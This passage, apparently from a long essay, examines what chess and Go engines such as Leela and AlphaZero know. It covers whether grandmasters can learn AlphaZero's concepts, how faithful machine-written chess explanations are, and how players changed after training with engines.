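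This is good evidence that a preference for safety plays a part, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. Most of the solutions are sacrifices, so almost anything that makes a network play more boldly should help it find them, whatever caused the original failure. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to overturn.

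The researchers also tested whether the network had been trained towards the wrong moves. Leela's network learns to imitate its search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They think the network's preference for safety, which helps it in ordinary games, carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. They saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but looked for the cause in only one, and they do not know how that network produces the preference.

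### From a mechanism to a prediction

To predict a chess network's move from its look-ahead mechanism, one has to know both what the mechanism found and what the rest of the network does with that result. Someone who had read only the first look-ahead study, and then checked that the same mechanism was active and had found the mate in one of the forgotten puzzles, would naturally but wrongly predict that the network would play it. The study kept only the puzzles that the network solved, so it could not have shown this kind of failure.

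How often this matters depends on the positions. The figures for the general set imply that the network forgot the solutions to roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles, so the prediction would usually be right. But the exceptions are concentrated among sacrifices, which is also where L12H12's role is clearest. A tester who saw only the final moves would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network cannot find certain mates in two, when a middle layer had already found them.

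These studies remove some opacity. It was an open question whether people could come to know units of a network larger than single weights, and they now know a few. Anyone with Leela's weights can check that L12H12 connects a later move with an earlier one, and can break the connection to see what happens. In Creel's terms, this recovers a little functional transparency. The network is as opaque as before by Humphreys' all-or-nothing definition, but slightly less opaque by Beisbart's graded one.

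The gain is still small. Nobody can explain how the network identifies the later move or judges the resulting position. Researchers still have to run the network to find out which move it will choose in a new position. The difficulty extends beyond chess. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and has shifted its focus to safety work that can be useful within 18 months.

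Even a complete account of the network's reasoning would show why it chose a move, but not whether the move is good. In a forgotten puzzle, for example, a preference for safety may explain why the network plays a quiet move, but that move misses a win.

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already written as a formula. A weighted sum of the handwritten terms explained less than half of the variation in the scores of Stockfish's network. Some of the rest probably comes from familiar ideas that the formulas measure badly, such as king safety, and some from the way those ideas combine. Part of it may come from ideas that no player has had yet.

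## Can grandmasters learn what a chess network knows?

To find an idea that no player has had, researchers need a method that doesn't start from a list of human concepts. Schut and colleagues, who set the 9.Bg5 puzzle, built one for AlphaZero and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn from the results. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint about the same experiment, adds some details about how the players worked.

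### Knowledge that only the machine has

Let $M$ be what a machine knows and $H$ what humans know. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains ideas such as king safety. Schut and colleagues wanted to explore $M - H$, what the machine knows and humans don't. Their main example comes from Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a very strange 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000.

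It isn't obvious that a network "knows" anything in the way Ruth knows why the queen sacrifice works. Schut and colleagues avoid this question by defining a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps with some task and "unit" means that it includes nothing irrelevant. Someone who has the concept of a beak, for instance, can use it to identify birds' beaks. To check that they have found a concept, the researchers teach it to another player or program and see whether the pupil gets better at a task. This test is less demanding than Hills' account of understanding, since a pupil can pass by finding better moves without explaining any of them.

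### From a search tree to a vector

The method starts with a single position, from which AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and records others that it rejected. In one published example, Black's king is exposed on f8, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept guides such a choice and corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

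Let $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ be the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and let $\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j}$ be the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the solution of

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T},$$

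where $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point. The quantity $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's components. Making it small tends to leave most components at zero, so the vector depends on few neurons. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality.

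As printed, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality. A working version has to require a margin, for instance that the chosen line score at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. Suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move their activations are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The first neuron is higher by 2 in the chosen line both times, while neither of the others is higher both times. The smallest vector that gives the required margin is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two neurons zero weight.

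The real layers are much larger. AlphaZero's layer 19 has 16,384 activations, far more than the number of inequalities that one position supplies, so some vector will almost always fit, even if the two lines differ only by chance. Finding a vector also doesn't identify the concept it might represent. Most of the work is therefore in choosing where to look and which vectors to keep.

Schut and colleagues looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The knowledge that separated the two versions must have come late in training. To select the layers, they compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19 the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The counts for the raw inputs were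 almost equal, 728 and 730, so the difference was not just due to AlphaZero's positions being more varied. This is some evidence that its games contain something human games lack, but an extra direction is not necessarily a useful idea.

### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to a weaker network. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions where the vector also ranks AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest version from AlphaZero's training that picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

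This step removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20 percent rule, which suggests that many vectors were removed because no suitable student disagreed with AlphaZero often enough, rather than because a student tried and failed to learn the concept.

The surviving vectors were useful for teaching. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student agreed with AlphaZero as often as a network that had trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

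The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from directions $\mathbf{u}^h_i$ that are typical of the activations for human games, and then from directions $\mathbf{u}^a_i$ that are typical of those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors,

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}^h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}^a_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

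A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the vector more accurately. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tested, which removed 27.1 percent of the vectors left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

"Novel" here means uncommon in human games, which is a weaker claim than "unknown to humans". A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts are related to familiar ones, but say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines and applies them. The grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so they could already find some of these moves.

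Another network also seems to have knowledge that humans have no words for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, and they describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. As with AlphaZero's later layers, a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. They also note that the network plays poorly at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Some of what looks alien may therefore be habits that suit ordinary positions rather than knowledge that would help people.

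### The grandmasters' lesson

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines, and in the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept, and they randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase.

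According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for the lesson, or about five minutes per puzzle for someone studying 12. Schut and colleagues marked an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments did not give the wrong reasons for it.

The journal article gives the number of puzzles each player solved.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
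|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's second score is uncertain. The preprint gives it as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The article still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles better than 15. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before. The first player accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved.

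Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Calculated in the usual way from 13 gains with this pattern, it would be at least about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

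### One success and one failure

The clearest success involves the concept behind 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmaster tested on this concept chose 21.g5 instead and solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player wrote that 21.Qd2 keeps a black knight off e4, protects f4 and places the queen better for a later b4, a push the player called "not natural".

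In AlphaZero's line, the plan takes many moves. The pawn goes to b4 on move 26, five moves after the queen move, and Black's queen captures it with check. White's king moves into the corner, and three moves after the pawn sacrifice White's queen reaches b2, on the file the pawn has left. White then gives up a knight on d5 to clear the third rank, so that a rook on h3 can cross to a3 and attack Black's queen.

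In the third phase, the same player solved two of the four new puzzles for this concept by finding the bishop moves 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6. The second is Black's move, so the player was not just repeating a manoeuvre from White's side.

The comment on 21.Qd2 is good evidence that the player understood that move, because AlphaZero supplied only moves and the player had to work out the reasons. The comment is weaker evidence that the player grasped the concept, because it doesn't mention anything 21.Qd2 has in common with the two bishop moves.

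Schut and colleagues were also unsure what the positions share, and tried to interpret the vector with a graph that links it to human concepts, including space (how much of the board a side controls). The link from the vector to space is positive, which they take to mean that the plan gains space. The link from space to the vector is negative, which they take to mean that the plan suits positions where White has little space to begin with. Both readings are reasonable, but the researchers chose them after seeing the signs, and could probably have explained the opposite signs too.

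Schut and colleagues describe a less dramatic failure. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's pawn move 33.g4 later missed another pawn move, 18.a4. Whatever the player saw in the first position did not carry over to the second, and it is hard to say why. The journal article lists overthinking and differences in difficulty among the factors that may have affected the scores. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one hard puzzle could turn an improvement into a decline.

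### Practice, imitation or understanding

The study had better controls for the student networks than for the grandmasters. Some networks learned from random positions instead of prototypes, so the researchers could measure how much the choice of positions mattered. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, and none took the second test without a lesson. The grandmasters' scores might have risen because they learned the concepts, got used to the format, or learned to expect strange moves.

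The last possibility could explain a lot. Suppose every puzzle has one obvious move, which is wrong, and three less obvious ones, one of which is AlphaZero's. A player who always chooses the obvious move would solve none of 12 puzzles. If the same player learned only to distrust that move and guessed among the other three, they would solve four on average, which is close to the first grandmaster's improvement from none to five.

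Two points count against this explanation. A player who was guessing would often have given the wrong reasons, and the researchers marked such answers wrong. Schut and colleagues also argue that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway, so a few surprising examples should change their habits less than a weaker player's. The first point is stronger, though it depends on how strictly the researchers judged the players' comments. The second is harder to reconcile with the result of the player who missed all 12 of the first puzzles.

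AlphaZero's choice of move also served as the answer key. In the positions from which the concepts came, a version of AlphaZero rated only 75 points lower chose a different move, and that version would still score about 39 points in 100 games against the stronger one. A grandmaster who disagreed with AlphaZero in such a position may therefore have picked a move that was nearly as good. When two moves are almost equal, learning to choose AlphaZero's is closer to learning to imitate it than to learning chess. This matters less in positions like the one with the queen retreat to c1, where every other plan loses the advantage, but both kinds of puzzle count equally toward the scores.

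Another weakness is that AlphaZero's idea worked in every test position, so the test could not reveal a player who simply tried it everywhere. Press and Golubev address this problem in their work on chess explanations, where a language model writes a chess idea as a short program that returns true or false for any position. The program should return true for positions that follow from the best move and false for positions that follow from a worse one. It should also return false for "nearby negatives", which they make by following the good line for some moves and then having the favoured side play a weaker move that loses the advantage. The idea's score is its lowest accuracy across these three kinds of position.

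In one of their cases, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the good positions from the bad ones, but it was also true of a very similar position without the advantage, so it could not have been the reason for the advantage. Grandmasters could take the same kind of test. After a lesson on the queen sacrifice, for instance, they could try to tell positions where the sacrifice wins from others where one small change makes it lose. Ruth would pass this test, unlike a player who had only become bolder.

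### An experiment with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with a simpler game, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of nodes joined by links, and each link won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike taking losses, so hardly anyone finds this strategy on their own, but a learning program found it in less than five minutes.

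The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw some of the previous generation's scores, chose one player to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They received no explanation, and they could not succeed by memorising a route because every network was new.

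Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In the mixed populations it spread quickly, and in nine of the 15 it lasted to the final generation, long after the machines had gone. Between about 30 and 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, while almost nobody in the all-human populations could. The all-human control group rules out practice as the explanation, and the written answers suggest that the people who gave them were not merely imitating.

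This makes it more plausible that the grandmasters also learned reasons from bare examples. But the strategy in this game fits into one sentence, "take losses early to reach the big rewards", and is well inside Michie's human window, whereas nobody has put the concept behind 21.Qd2 into a sentence. The chess study also does not meet Michie's standard for an ultra-strong learner, which requires people to do better than they would by studying the data alone. The grandmasters were given only data, namely positions and moves that a program had selected, and no other group studied a different selection.

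The grandmasters probably did learn something from AlphaZero's lines. The comment on 21.Qd2 suggests real understanding of at least one plan, but the scores could reflect either such understanding or a general willingness to play unusual moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

No replication with grandmasters appears to have been published. The puzzles are public, so other researchers could repeat the lesson and add a control group, but DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the players' individual answers remain private. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela, a network anyone can download, and comes with code. Researchers could use it to prepare new lessons from Leela and teach them to players below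 world championship level, who are much easier to recruit in large numbers.

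## Can an engine's move be explained in words?

In the study by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves and had to find the reasons themselves. A language model can supply reasons in fluent English, but people want explanations for different purposes. Some want to play better, some want a true reason why the move is good, and others want to know what made the engine choose it. The last group needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what actually produced the output.

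An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, for instance, a preference for safety may faithfully explain the quiet move without being a good reason to play it. Ruth's account of 9.Bg5 gives a real chess reason, whether or not anything in AlphaZero's network corresponds to it. The rule "put the bishop on g5, and go back to e3 if a pawn attacks it" would help Nina play the line without giving any reason for it.

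In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program to comment on chess moves, using remarks from an online forum. Later systems gave a language model an engine's evaluations and its suggested lines. Jaechang Kim and colleagues (2025) also probed Leela's network for 21 concepts and, as Press and Golubev describe it, passed the five highest-ranked to the language model. According to Cui and colleagues, researchers judged such comments by their overlap with human ones or by asking another language model to grade them. Neither method shows whether a comment helps anyone play better.

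### Can a player follow the description?

Cui and colleagues tested their descriptions on players. Each description gives a strategy for a whole puzzle, including how to answer different replies. To find the strategy, they use Stockfish's best move on each of the solver's turns and keep only its three top-ranked replies on each of the opponent's turns. If the solver makes three moves, this leaves 13 moves to describe, compared with about 1,260 if the opponent could play any of 35 legal moves each time. OpenAI's o3, a language model, then turns this pruned tree of moves into a short paragraph.

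The player keeps the paragraph in view while solving the puzzle. After each of the player's moves, the test tries three replies, finds the one that the player answers worst, and continues from there. Stockfish evaluates the final position at $c$ centipawns, which a formula converts to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368c}}.$$

An even position scores 0.5, and a lead of two pawns scores 0.68.

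Thirty university students each played 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. They had no help with ten, the book's solution for another ten, and o3's description for the rest. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions.

| Replies tested | No help | Book's solution | Machine's description | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at each turn | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |
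| Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |

Against three replies, the book closed about a third of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and the machine's description closed about 27 percent. This difference is too small to mean much in a group of 30 whose scores varied by about 0.12. More interestingly, the machine's text did better on the main line but lost its lead when the opponent could deviate, even though the machine had the same three replies available when it wrote. The book's solutions are much shorter and usually give just the key idea, so readers may have found it easier to apply that idea to a new reply than to find the right branch in a dense paragraph.

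Cui and colleagues found that naming the relevant concepts, such as a fork, helped much less than describing the moves, though they tested this only with language models as players. The model o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of concepts and 0.813 with a description of the tree of moves. A weaker model scored 0.195 without help, 0.320 with the concepts and 0.580 with the description. A player who reads "fork" still has to find out which piece makes the fork and on which square.

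The students' results show that people can follow machine-written instructions, much as Nina can follow her coach, but not that anyone became a better player. To test for improvement, the researchers would have had to take the descriptions away and set new puzzles with the same ideas, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

The machine's text can also lead a student who trusts it to the right moves but mislead them about what those moves win. In one of the puzzles, White's queen captures a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, a white knight gives check on c7 and attacks the queen, so White wins the queen back and ends up a knight ahead. The book explains this in one sentence. The machine's text recommends the same moves but calls the captured knight a pawn.

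### Are the reasons true, and are they reasons?

Such errors are common. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split comments on chess moves into small claims and had a language model check each one with chess software. One comment praised moving the queen to e4 for centralising it, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to invade along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file.

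Across 325 moves, GPT-5.4 got 22.0 percent of its checkable claims wrong when it worked alone and 9.2 percent when it could consult an engine and other chess tools. Newer models may well do better. However, the checker probably missed some errors, since human players agreed with at least 83 percent of its rejections but at most 57 percent of its acceptances.

A comment can also be accurate but leave out important ideas. Hebbar and colleagues compared the comments with ideas from expert annotations, and the best model covered only about 58 percent of those ideas. Access to tools more than halved GPT-5.4's errors but left its coverage unchanged at about 44 percent. The tools supplied facts about the position, but the model still had to work out which ones mattered.

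Press and Golubev use a stricter test to catch accidental facts, such as the pawn on d6. They show a language model four positions that follow from the best move and four that follow from a worse one, and ask for motifs, their name for chess ideas written as short programs. They then test each motif on 24 new positions, eight of each kind and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its accuracy on the worst of these three groups, so one that is right about seven positions in the first group, six in the second and two in the third scores 25 percent.

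When asked directly for motifs, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Every nearby negative also met that condition, so the motif scored zero.

Their remedy, BinProp, first has the model build a library of motifs. The model proposes a motif, and an evaluator tests it on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. For instance, "ahead in material" is true of 61.5 percent of the better positions and 5.5 percent of the worse ones. The evaluator keeps a motif if the difference between the two percentages is more than one point and the motif does not largely repeat another. It then returns the result to the model, which tries again. This process runs for 100 rounds. To explain a move, BinProp picks the motifs from the library that best combine a large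 difference with a good fit to the eight example positions.

With BinProp, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6 percent, the highest of eight models, but the scale is severe. A program that answered at random would average about 35 percent, because its mistakes would be spread evenly over the three groups. A real motif tends to give the same answer for closely related positions, so it often fails a whole group at once. Many of the motifs fail on at least one kind of position, but they may contain chess knowledge despite the low average.

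A high score also doesn't make a motif easy to understand. Nineteen of the 20 motifs in Fable 5's library combine several ideas. One of them, "positional edge at level material", covers piece mobility, pressure on the enemy king, passed pawns, open files, the king's shelter and the bishop pair. This is close to the sum of features in the old Stockfish, and a player learns rather little from being told that the motif holds after one move and not after another. Michie would probably have placed many of these motifs outside the human window.

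Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting and preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time. The score also does not cover the prose they judged, because a language model writes it from the motifs after the scoring.

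Press and Golubev also applied their test to strategy descriptions made with Cui and colleagues' method. These scored 2.4 percent, although descriptions of that kind had helped the students. Both results can be true because a list of moves for one puzzle can be useful without containing any idea that applies to other positions.

### A language model joined to Leela

All these explanations come from language models that receive at most an engine's moves and evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues instead gave a language model access to Leela's internal activations. Their system, QUEEN, joins Leela's BT5 network to a small general-purpose language model. They inserted new layers between the language model's own to read Leela's activations for the 64 squares. They trained these new layers on questions with checkable answers, first about where pieces stand and later about which pieces would attack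 a square after several more moves. By the end of training, the system answered at least 96 percent of each type of question correctly.

It then learned to write explanations from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and improved them in a loop modelled on AlphaZero's training:

1. The system analyses a position and proposes three moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of them. If it recommends a serious mistake in one of these positions, the process starts again from there.
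3. A program compares the three evaluations and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If the opponent stands at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns, it picks the move that leads to −2.25.
4. Another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
5. The system trains on the merged explanation, unless Stockfish finds its main line worse than the one in the original analysis.

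Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. The estimate is rough because it rests on 32 games, and in one round the rating fell by about 100 points, but the overall gain is far too large to be due to chance. In 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's recommended move was a serious mistake only 2.9 percent of the time, and 66.6 percent of its principal variations contained no such mistake.

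The evidence about the prose is much weaker. Bhaskar and colleagues used no human readers and had GPT-5.6 Sol mark the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN got 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts. Under the marking instructions, a 3 means that an explanation has serious errors but is generally correct, and a 2 means that it consists mostly of serious errors. Sol gave its own explanations 3.61. It also gave 4.94 for fluency to a small chess model that had lost all 32 of its games.

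In one of the paper's sample explanations, QUEEN recommends a sensible queen move to c2 but writes that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, though knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with the bishop pair without mentioning that White has both bishops too.

A language model may not be a good judge of such things. Hebbar and colleagues studied an earlier automatic judge, which also saw engine analysis. The judge gave high marks for relevance to 96.9 percent of GPT-5.4's comments, and to the same share of those in which at least half the claims were false. QUEEN's judge had detailed instructions to look for errors, so it may have done better, but nobody compared its marks with those of chess players.

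### Does the prose describe what caused the move?

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that influenced the output. A better chess player or a stricter judge could tell whether QUEEN's prose describes the position correctly, but not whether it is faithful to those computations.

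The usual way to test an explanation of a model's answer is to intervene on the model's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from research at Anthropic. A model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers thought it reached "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas. They replaced that representation with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

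Bhaskar and colleagues report no comparable test for QUEEN. If QUEEN's explanation for a knight move cites a fork, researchers could disturb the activations that carry information about the fork, as others did with look-ahead in an earlier Leela network. A faithful explanation should change along with the move. QUEEN generates its explanation before its move, so researchers could also edit the sentence about the fork, let QUEEN continue from the edited text, and see whether it still outputs the knight move.

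The paper compares QUEEN's moves with Leela's. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 538. This makes it unlikely that QUEEN just copies Leela's choice and then generates a justification, though it doesn't show that the prose causes the choice. The disagreement also means that QUEEN can't be used to explain Leela's moves, because in more than half of these positions it explains a move that Leela would not have played.

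The training loop gives a reason for doubt. The program picks the best move by comparing numbers before the other language model merges the three analyses. The model is told to keep that move even if the analyses make another sound better. QUEEN therefore learns from texts that justify a move chosen without them. It might still come to use its own prose to choose moves, but nothing in the training requires this.

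Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested ordinary language models more directly. Parfenova deleted all mention of the recommended move from explanations of endgame puzzles and asked two other models to guess it. They found the move 68 and 74 percent of the time with the full text, but only 7 and 2 percent with the deletions, hardly better than the 5 and 1 percent from the board alone. The explanations helped mainly by naming the move. The models in this test were weak at chess and often gave no readable answer, so stronger ones might have got more out of the remaining text.

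Parfenova also gave a model explanations that belonged to other puzzles. For two of the three styles of explanation, the correct move then appeared among the model's top three choices much less often, for example in 26 percent of puzzles instead of 42. So text about a different position can still affect the choice of move. For QUEEN, an edit that changed the move would therefore not be enough to show faithfulness. The move would have to change in the way the stated reason predicts.

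Perhaps not everything in the network can be put into words. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the term "verbalization debt" for what is lost when an engine's knowledge is turned into text. They built a system like QUEEN and compared it with a version that received only a written summary of Leela's output. People preferred the commentary from the system with access to Leela's activations, for both strategic insight and depth. But the summary contained little more than the top moves with their probabilities and values, so the result only shows the loss from that summary, and a fuller description might leave out less. Richer commentary could also be just as unfaithful to the engine.

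Another approach is to translate activations directly into English. One network writes a description of an activation, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and the pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify something without explaining it. "The position after move 20 of the second game" would let anyone with the game records rebuild that position, but it contains nothing about who stands better or why. Editing such descriptions has sometimes changed a model's output as expected. In one case, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the model's planned rhyme about half the time. This is better evidence than a close match, but it comes from language models, not chess engines.

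### What a learner could get wrong

Machine-written explanations have helped people find good moves while they could see the text. Some also give reasons that remain correct in new positions, though most of those tested did not do so reliably. Nobody has shown that an explanation of a chess engine's move describes what caused the move.

For someone who only wants to learn chess, the lack of faithfulness may not matter. A coach can explain Leela's move well without knowing anything about its network. But a flawed reason can mislead a student if it sounds right and comes with a good move. Suppose a program recommends 9.Bg5 with the explanation that White can later give up the queen because Black's king lacks defenders. A careful student checks the move with Stockfish, finds that it is good, and takes this as support for the explanation too. In the next game, the king has just as few defenders,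 but the sacrifice loses because the pawn is on h7.

Familiar chess terms in an explanation don't guarantee that the recommended move is correct. In the rook endings that Parfenova studied, explanations that mentioned a suitable motif made the recommended move easier to guess, but that move was correct in only 9 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when no such motif appeared. The sample was small, so the motifs may not have lowered accuracy, but they clearly weren't a sign of quality.

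Faithfulness matters more to a player who has to decide when to trust the engine. Suppose Leela's network plays a quiet rook move in a forgotten puzzle, and a language model explains that the rook now controls an open file. That may be true, but it would give the player no reason to look further. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text that seems rational can increase people's trust without justifying it. A player who knew that the network tends to reject sacrifices in favour of safety would check for a sacrifice before accepting the move.

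## Do players who train with engines understand more or less?

For decades, players have trained with engines that don't explain their moves in words. Chess computers went on sale in the 1970s, and superhuman Go programs became freely available in 2017, so researchers can compare how people played before and after. Most of their studies score moves, because an engine can score millions of them automatically. These scores show whether people play better, but researchers have to infer whether they also understand more, based on where the improvement appears.

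### Chess computers as sparring partners

Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, drawing on the tournament records of more than 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their lead after 1989.

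Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, enough to lift a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 points in 100 games. The average covers every player in a region, whether or not they used a computer, so the benefit to users was probably larger. Players weaker than the best computer on sale gained most, as did those in countries with few chess events. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the machines made up for a shortage of human opponents.

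Much else changed for Soviet players around 1989, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of chess computers. Early machines tended to repeat the same first move as White, so people usually trained against them with the white pieces. Western players improved more as White than as Black, which suggests the computers helped, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The study measures results rather than understanding, but it did find a gap in what the players had learned. Players with access to chess computers were less likely to exploit an opponent's bad mistake and win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that these players had less practice at punishing human lapses, because machines don't lose concentration. A player can therefore have a higher rating and still be weak in one part of the game.

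### Go after AlphaGo

Early chess computers were weaker than the best players, but Go professionals suddenly had a far stronger program to learn from. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. Before the first free program of this kind came out, a professional's average move gave a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move did. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or nearly a third. Professional matches ban such programs, so the players had to find the better moves themselves. Young players improved more than older ones.

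Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, went back much further, to 1950, and scored 5.8 million moves. Each move's score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between its win rate and that of the program's best move. If the best move wins 55 percent of the time and the player's move wins 52 percent, the player's move scores 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

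Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that led to a sequence no professional in their records had played before. After 2016, players began to leave known sequences earlier. Before then, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Familiar moves have since improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which leaves novel moves only 0.09 points worse. Novelty may have helped players improve, or better players may have been freer to experiment. Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

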